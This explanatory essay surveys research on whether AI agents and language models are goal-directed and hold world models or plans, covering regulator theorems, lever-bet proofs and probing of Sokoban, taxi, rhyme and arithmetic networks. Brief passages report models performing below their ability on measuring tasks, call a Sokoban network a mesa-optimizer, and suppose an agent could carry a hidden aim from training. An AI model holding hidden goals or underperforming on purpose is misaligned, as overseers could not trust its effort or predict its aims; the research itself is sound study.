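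Researchers gave eight language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stacking tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using unreliable measurements that it could repeat. Separate tests showed how well each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so.

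No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Those two also scored very high on a planning and building task, though neither could do it perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the others when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

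The tests date from March and April 2025, and all eight models are now far behind the best, so the distinction matters more than the rankings. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and skipping measurements could serve that goal instead.

### Does everything maximize something?

An old objection to all such measures is that some utility function fits any behaviour whatever. Take a policy $\pi$ that always responds to the same history $h$ with the same action, and define

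$$u(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=\pi(h),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy maximizes $u$. An even simpler choice is a function that is zero everywhere, which every policy maximizes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that we could say a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

The objection is correct, but functions like these are useless for prediction. We can't write down $u$ until we know everything the system will do, and the zero function rules nothing out. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring outcomes in the world rather than the system's own actions. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. We can also prefer simple utility functions and check whether a goal inferred in one setting predicts behaviour in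 another.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their language model had to reach a goal square in a grid, and it did about equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid. When they added a key that had no use, the model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Assuming that the model had the goal of reaching the square predicted its behaviour well, and adding a tendency to go for keys improved the prediction.

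We can't always identify a system's goal by choosing the simplest description of its behaviour. A mouse that likes cheese and always makes the best choice behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always makes the worst choice, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. But we don't have to choose between them to predict what the mouse will do.

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a goal depends on a frame of reference, which includes the observer's standard for what counts as meaningful goal pursuit. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet it can be measured. This comparison only partly answers the objection, because physicists have exact rules for converting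 speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of their frames to future work.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. Some of its examples support this argument less than they seem to. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about get the same score, but the experimenter can add some cheese. If two mice react to each other's choices, the calculations soon become too long to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

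They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that their classifiers may be at fault. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a goal can be found in a network's activity while it is running.

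Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, testing the robot trained on red drinks cans with a blue can would rule out some descriptions of its goal but leave many others. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch systems act among other agents in realistic simulations than try to define the systems' goals. This avoids choosing a description, but only for the situations in the simulation. To predict what the robot will do anywhere else, we still have to guess which features of those situations affected its behaviour, and one way to do that is to guess its goal.

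## Does competence mathematically require a world model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved something close to the thesis that every competent machine has a world model. A proof of that thesis would make it unnecessary to inspect each machine for one. They defined a *regulator* as anything that keeps outcomes steady against disturbances, such as an airport's control tower or a hunter adjusting his aim as a pheasant flies past. Designers of regulators had treated model-building as optional, and Conant and Ashby thought their theorem made it compulsory. They also concluded that a brain, insofar as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment. If they were right, Brooks's attempt to build competent robots without world models was bound to fail.

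### What the good regulator theorem proves

Something happens in the system, such as a fall in the outdoor temperature. The regulator responds, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

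To prove the theorem, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. By using one response a little more often and the other a little less, it could make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. So if the entropy is as low as possible, all the regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one response for each event and drop the others without raising the entropy. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event in the system, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

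Suppose a heater runs high in cold weather, low in mild weather and not at all in hot weather. Those three rules are a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but they don't include how fast the walls lose heat, and nobody could use them to predict what would happen if the heater stayed off in January. Conant and Ashby also admit that some equally successful regulators are not models even in this sense, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

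The rule might even prescribe the same response to every event, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. A commenter on Wentworth's post about the theorem gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage, where efforts to clean them succeed only some of the time. A regulator that does nothing gets the same outcome every day, so the outcome's entropy is zero and the regulator counts as a good one with a model of the city. Another commenter correctly replies that Conant and Ashby openly defined "good" to mean only good at keeping things regular, but that definition doesn't make doing nothing a model of the city.

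In his post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth explains that every optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is, according to the proof, *equivalent* to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses its response from that alone. It doesn't follow that the regulator works out the state internally. The mathematician John Baez had earlier reported getting stuck in the 1970 paper because it didn't clearly state its assumptions or its conclusion. According to the blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021), learning a "model" of this kind is not much different from model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards what to do without learning to predict the effects.

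Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving the regulator its information in two steps. For example, a caretaker reads the weather forecast in the morning but finds out only at noon whether to paint a fence, mow a lawn or move a piano. If every difference in the forecast would change the best way of doing at least one of these jobs, an optimal caretaker has to remember everything the forecast revealed about the weather. If painting were the only possible job, it would be enough to remember "take the brushes". So the need for a model comes from having many possible tasks, an idea that reappears in the strongest of the later theorems.

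### A plant waterer with beliefs

Virgo and colleagues replaced the 1970 definition of a model with one that involves beliefs. They start from the same good set $G$ as before, the states that count as success, and give the name *regulating set* to $R$, the part of $G$ that the system never leaves. Each member of $R$ pairs an internal state $x$ of the agent with a state $y$ of its environment, so the observer can use $R$ to define what the agent "believes" when it is in state $x$:

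$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

These are the states $y$ of the environment that occur together with $x$ in the regulating set.

The map $\psi$ is a *consistent belief map* if the beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Let $r(x)$ be the agent's action in state $x$, and let $u(x,s)$ be its next internal state after a sensor reading $s$. A reasoner who starts with the beliefs $\psi(x)$ can work out which states of the environment are still possible after that action and that reading. The agent's new beliefs must include all of them:

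$$\text{update}\big(\psi(x),\,r(x),\,s\big)\subseteq\psi\big(u(x,s)\big).$$

They may include others too, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

Imagine a device that looks after a plant. The moisture of the soil runs from 0 to 4, and the plant does well between 1 and 3. Each day the device either waters, which raises the moisture by one, or rests, which lets it fall by one. In the evening a sensor reads "dry" if the moisture is 0 or 1, and "wet" if it is higher. After "dry" the device waters the next day, and after "wet" it rests. One regulating set is

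$$R=\{(\text{water},1),\ (\text{rest},2),\ (\text{rest},3)\}.$$

If the device waters when the moisture is 1, the moisture rises to 2, the sensor reads "wet" and the device rests next. If the device rests when the moisture is 2, the moisture falls to 1 and the device waters again. If it rests when the moisture is 3, the moisture falls to 2 and the device rests for another day.

An observer can therefore say that the device believes the moisture is 1 when it is about to water, and 2 or 3 when it is about to rest. After a day of rest, the moisture must be 1 or 2. If the sensor reads "dry", only 1 is possible, and the device switches to the state for that belief. If the sensor reads "wet", only 2 is possible, but the device stays in the state for "2 or 3", so its state doesn't record that 3 has been ruled out.

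Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and never include a state that counts as failure. Their theorem also covers unnecessarily complex regulators, which Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem excludes.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and advise against taking it too seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective should match what the detective knows. Most of the systems that interest Virgo and colleagues, including Beer's agent, lie in between. Cases like the doorstop lead them to reject Conant and Ashby's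 conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success and which regulating set to use. The smaller set $\{(\text{water},1),(\text{rest},2)\}$ would also have worked for the plant waterer. With that set, the device counts as certain that the moisture is 2 when it rests, although its wiring is the same. The observer's choices are still constrained. If the sensor were wired backwards, the soil would soon be parched or waterlogged from any starting point, so no regulating set would exist.

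The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves. On this reading, a bacterium that keeps itself alive has a model of its surroundings, and Virgo and colleagues suggest a connection with what enactivists call sense-making. This is compatible with enactivism because the model describes how the cell and its surroundings behave together. It is also compatible with Brooks's position, since an observer could attribute beliefs about drinks cans to his robot Herbert without finding the internal representations that Brooks said it lacked.

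### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion by demanding more of the agent. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, there is a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the next state is $s'$. A world model, in their sense, is a good approximation to these probabilities. Anyone who has one can simulate the environment and predict the results of any plan.

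The agent receives a goal as an input and has to act on it without practising first. A simple goal is to reach a certain state eventually, or at the very next step. Simple goals can be chained into sequences, and sequences can be joined by "or". One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal $g$ up to depth $n$,

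$$P(\text{agent achieves } g)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent achieves } g).$$

Under these conditions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 51. The error is then at most

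$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{50\times0.9}}\approx0.105.$$

To see where the estimate comes from, imagine a robot in a building where pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. We want to know how often, so we give the robot this goal: "Either raise your left arm now, and then have the door open on at most 12 of your next 25 pulls, or raise your right arm now, and have it open on more than 12." The robot can't influence the door except by pulling the lever, so it can only bet on which result is more likely, and the arm it raises reveals its bet. This goal has a depth of 51, one for the arm and two for each pull.

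We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 12. If the door opens half the time, it opens on at most 11 of 25 pulls with a probability of about 0.345, and on more than 11 with a probability of 0.655. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot has to choose the more likely outcome and raise its right arm. With 13 in place of 11, the two probabilities swap and it has to raise its left. As the number increases, the robot must therefore switch from right to left at 12 or 13. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.46 or 0.50. The error is therefore at most 0.04, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.105.

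The error bound also shows how inaccurate a competent agent's world model can be. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (a failure rate of 0.9) is still informative if its goals are long enough, since a depth of 451 gives the same bound of 0.105. But the agent's model may contain almost no information about how often a rare event happens. If the door opens on one pull in a hundred, the bound at depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

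Agents with only immediate goals need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals concern the very next step, its choices put no limits on any transition probability, even if those choices are optimal. To open a door in one step, an agent has to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all the buttons work equally well, any choice is optimal, whether they work always or almost never. So the theory itself doesn't require reactive robots to have a world model.

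They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 as depth increased, then levelled off at about 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low.

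However, these agents were model-based, in that each had learned explicit transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it is not evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one. Only the theorem supports that claim, and experiments on trained networks have to test it separately.

The theorem depends on goals that are bets about frequencies, and this seems to me its weakest point as an argument about everyday competence. A household robot that is excellent at fetching and cleaning but hopeless at bets about levers wouldn't meet the condition. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of goals, and that other sets would probably work too. Ordinary long tasks do often involve hidden bets. For example, their maintenance robot has to weigh the chance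 of a successful repair against the chance of finding an engineer. But we don't yet know how much of the world model a realistic set of chores would reveal.

### Hidden states and random choices

The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Allowing random actions only makes the estimate less precise. For the robot with the lever, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 pulls, the error bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. The failure rate must also stay below one half, because otherwise the robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, and we would learn nothing from its choice.

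The theorem for hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent only has to choose the right bet at the start. After that it can wander at random, and since the goals have no deadline, it will eventually make the required number of pulls. It may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

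An agent that sees nothing can't discover how often a door opens, so it would have to get this information from somewhere else, such as its designers. The theorem shows what a competent agent must know, but not that any agent could learn it. Cifuentes also explains that the result depends on how we word the goals. In the theorem, the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can be optimal while knowing nothing about the transition probabilities.

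Cifuentes also requires the agent to be good at fewer goals. The bet on "at most 12 of 25" counts as a single goal, but written out in full it joins millions of possible sequences with "or". Goals that join just two sequences, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row, are enough. The agent therefore needs less competence, though such goals are still bets.

### What an agent has to remember

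Succeeding in a changed environment can take more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a button always switches on two lamps at the same moment. An agent can plan with the button without knowing whether one lamp triggers the other, but it needs to know this to predict what the button will do after somebody unscrews one of the lamps. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a model of what causes what.

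In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what a generalist agent must keep in memory if nobody tells it which environment it is in. Suppose the agent can reach the same state with the same goal in two environments, but the right action there differs. If it performs nearly optimally in both, its memory on arrival must usually differ between them. The agent's action depends only on its goal and its memory, so if its memory were the same too, it would act the same way in both environments and go wrong in at least one. The closer the agent comes to optimal behaviour, the less its memory states in the two environments can overlap.

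In a small test called ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. The agent is given the target arm, but the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half the episodes. An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time. Always committing to one arm would have achieved 50%, but conflicting experience often left this agent stuck at the fork until time ran out. An agent that also received its last few positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and one that received a label indicating whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

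Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the networks' internal activity showed if the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, it did not, because nothing in the corridor indicates this. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, a simple classifier could tell from the activity in 97% to 100% of cases for the agents with memory, but did no better than chance for the one without. The theorem compares an agent with one that knows the controls from the start, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

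A further theorem covers an agent whose memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of test goals. From such a memory, one can also calculate approximately what each action will do next. As with the levers, the useful information adds up to a world model because it covers a wide range of goals.

An agent doesn't have to remember something if it can leave a record of it in the world. If a ForkWorld agent could drop a pebble in the corridor when it found the controls swapped, it would see the pebble on its return, and the two situations would no longer look the same. Herbert worked somewhat like this when its arm responded to its stopped wheels. But a desert ant on bare ground has nowhere to leave such a record, so it needs an internal one.

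### What follows for Brooks

None of these theorems rules out the robots that Brooks built. Allen and Herbert served fixed purposes, and nobody could test them by giving them new goals. Toto could accept different destinations, but it had a map. The theorems also don't limit how complicated a fixed routine can be. A machine that does one thing superbly may need only the right response to each situation, and if it can always sense which situation it is in, it doesn't need memory either.

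Brooks's larger ambition is harder to defend. Richens and colleagues read him as proposing that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of sensing and acting, without the agent learning explicit representations of the world. But if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy must contain information about the effects of its actions. Such an agent still has to learn how the world behaves, even if it has no explicit model.

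This doesn't refute claim (a), that a system has no *central* world model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent might not use to plan. Suppose an enormous table lists the correct arm to raise for every possible bet about the lever. We could find the probability of the door opening by looking for where the entries switch from right to left, although no entry contains that probability and nothing in the table calculates with it. Because we could use the table to predict what the lever will do, it contains an implicit world model, which Brooks could accept without putting a planner back into his robots. Such a table is hardly practical, and a compact network that gives the same answers may well have to calculate something, but that is a guess the theorem doesn't settle.

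Claim (c), that a system has no representations of any kind, is harder to defend. When two environments look the same but require different actions, a successful agent that leaves no record outside itself must have an internal state that differs between them and affects what it does. Such a state is very close to a representation, though a radical enactivist can still deny that it is true or false of anything.

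The theorems show almost nothing about goals, because Richens and colleagues assume that somebody gives the agent a goal and that the agent acts on it. The robot with the lever might know exactly how every door in the building behaves and still have no aim except the one in its latest instruction. It might also have picked up an aim of its own in training, stored or implicit, that shows only when nobody has given it an instruction, and it would answer our bets the same way in either case.

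## What world models and plans do trained networks contain?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough long goals has a policy that encodes a world model. The agent might never use that model, so researchers have to look at what happens inside a network while it runs to find out whether it uses a model or a plan. Several groups have done this with networks that had no map, model or planner built in, so any they found had to come from training.

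### Reading a network and editing it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These numbers, called *activations*, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A *probe* is a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activations. Suppose we want to know whether a network that gives directions to taxis keeps track of where the taxi is. We record its activations on thousands of journeys, note the taxi's true location each time, and train the probe to predict one from the other. The commonest kind of probe computes

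$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the results into a probability for each possible location. We then test the probe on new journeys. Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more powerful one might work out the location for itself.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations, leave everything else alone, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They can delete some activations, push them in a chosen direction, or *patch* them, which means replacing them with activations from a run on a different input. If the taxi network uses its record of the taxi's location, changing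 the record to a different corner should make the network give directions from that corner.

Probing and patching can give very different answers. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied both to rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui gave language models a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and examined the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest models of three families, a probe on these activations could often predict the word that would end the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a first line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the completions to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the probe had also worked, patching had almost no effect because those models kept relying on the activations at the word "fright" itself.

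### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested agents that could sense only their own movement. The agents received the coordinates of a destination in simulated copies of real houses and were rewarded for getting closer to it and for arriving. In houses they had never visited, they reached the destination 95% of the time. Agents without memory almost never did, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

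In their main experiment, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent reach its destination, copied its final memory into a second agent, and sent the second agent from the same start to the same destination. They scored efficiency by comparing each route with the shortest possible one, counting failures as zero. The first agent scored 63% and the second 85%, because the second cut out the detours the first had made while feeling its way around obstacles. The second agent did equally well in the opposite direction, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat. When the second agent started with a blank memory, or with one from an untrained network, it scored about 13 points lower.

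Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to use the first one's memory. The transplant therefore shows that the memory contains usable information about the layout of the house, but it doesn't show whether the first agent used that information as a map. They found no convincing maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera, and suspect that sight allows simpler solutions. Brooks would probably have expected this, since a robot that can see a wall has less need to remember it.

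### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. A type of network called DRC plays Sokoban very well. It learns from reward alone and has no explicit model of the game, but its layers run several times before each move, which gives it time to compute.

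In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as they should if the agent was still working on a plan.

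Then they edited the plans. To make the agent "intend" a certain move on the square $(x,y)$, they took the direction $\mathbf{w}_k$ that the probe had learned for that move and added it to the activations $\mathbf{g}_{x,y}$ for the square:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

They used puzzles with a short solution and a long one, and made edits that ruled out the short route and marked the start of the long one. At the network's last layer, edits to the agent's path made it solve the puzzle the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. Edits to a box's path worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits. The plans therefore guide what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker, and consisted mostly of examples in which it dropped a blocked route for a better one.

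Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out how a network of the same type builds its plans. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers covering the board. In some grids, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right, and in others it means left, up or down. Parts of the planned paths are stored in 59 of the grids. When the researchers erased what these grids had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

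The network extends its plans one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. To continue a path to the right, its weights copy the high number to the next square on the right, which is where a pushed box would end up. The weights therefore contain part of a world model. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. If two paths lead from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. When they multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

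This is search, since the network generates candidate paths and chooses among them by strength. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. But a path's strength differs from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step, because the strength doesn't record how long the path is. Shorter paths usually win because their two ends meet sooner. An observer would say that the network wants short solutions, and this would predict its play quite well, but that goal is implicit in the timing of the search, even though the network's plans are explicit.

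### What language models prepare in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a more readable stand-in built from 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers gave the model a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features in the real model and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed, but only when they did this at the line break.

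The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for roughly a quarter of the inputs they tried. The examples show that a language model can choose a word well in advance, but not how often it does.

How common planning seems also depends on what counts as a plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) changed which rhymes many models produced by adding directions to their activations, and they take this as evidence of implicit planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, which requires the representation of a future word to help cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. Some models pass this test in simple sentences.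 When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

Arghal and colleagues got similarly mixed results from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model they tested on grids. The model was given the whole grid as text, so it needed no memory to navigate. A small neural network, used as a probe, correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from the model's activations. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but did poorly on walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map, though some moves would match by chance.

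Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's upcoming moves. After the model had finished its written reasoning, their decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the next five moves all correct in at most 7% of cases, which is still far better than chance. Patching single layers at the places where their probes had worked did not change the model's behaviour. Editing all layers at once did, but only at certain points in the text. The model contains a coarse map and the beginnings of a plan, but nobody has shown that it uses the map found by the probes to choose its moves.

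### Arithmetic by many small rules

A network can also be competent without anything like a plan or a method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" when they must answer immediately. The researchers used patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

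Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. One responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range a little more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Suppose one group of neurons makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets a boost from all three groups, so the network can arrive at it without any single neuron doing the subtraction.

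Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this sort. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, rules still applied, but they gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

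The interventions provide strong evidence that the rules produce the models' answers. The study covers only models that read a number like 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to use the column-by-column method that children learn. All four models are also old, and current ones can write out their working. The study shows that good performance on a task with a well-known algorithm does not prove that a network has learned that algorithm.

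### The taxi network

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The directions gave the starting point, the destination and a series of turns such as "north-east", and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on slightly altered shortest routes, and a third on random walks. All three almost always chose legal turns, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

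Vafa and colleagues explain with a game why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random knows nothing about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. A better test uses two different routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ that end at the same corner with the same destination. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations that the network accepts after the route $s$, a network with an accurate map should have

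$$L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

On this test, where a perfect map would score 1, the network trained on random routes scored 0.50, and the two trained on shorter routes scored 0.10 and 0.05. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street plan that fit the random-route network's directions, and got a tangle of impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

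Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same kind of networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random routes. They could read the taxi's location from its activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and recover most of the streets. They then changed the network's record of the taxi's location to a corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network gave the move that would have been right from the new corner. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when they inserted a random corner.

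The network also has a set of activations that encode the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they fixed the compass to point north, the taxi went north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places. Like the fruit fly's intended heading, the compass is a single identifiable state that steers the whole system.

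The network can have a good map and still give bad directions because it stores about 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. On unusually long and difficult rides, the signal for the true location weakens, and the network may respond as if it were at a different corner. This is often harmless, because corners with the same legal turns have similar representations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The remaining errors show that either the network has problems besides losing track of its location or this repair is incomplete. Vafa and colleagues were right that the network is unreliable, but their reconstruction couldn't show whether the network had a bad map or used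 a good one badly.

The networks trained on shorter routes come closer to what Brooks had in mind. In the shortest-route network, only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, and a probe recovered less than a quarter of the streets, but the goal compass worked. The network does keep track of its position to some extent, since a probe in the earlier study read the location correctly in 91% of examples. The network was also very fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%. With half of its turns replaced, the random-route network still produced valid rides 93% of the time.

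The difference probably comes from the routes used in training. A network trained only on efficient routes can do well by tracking the direction of travel and which turns usually follow which, while one trained on random routes has to represent where any turn leads. The random-route network also had far more data. But the network trained on altered shortest routes was much larger than the first network and had ten times as many rides, and its map was hardly better.

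### Strong chess without a search program

Chess programs traditionally search through millions of possible continuations. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play without this search. They used 10 million games in which Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had scored the legal moves, and the network learned to predict those scores directly from the position. By playing the move with the highest predicted score, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

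This result shows less than people often claim when they cite it as proof that intuition can replace search. The program still compares every legal move by a score, so in a minimal sense it searches one move deep. The network may also have learned to search further ahead internally, although nobody gave it a procedure for doing so.

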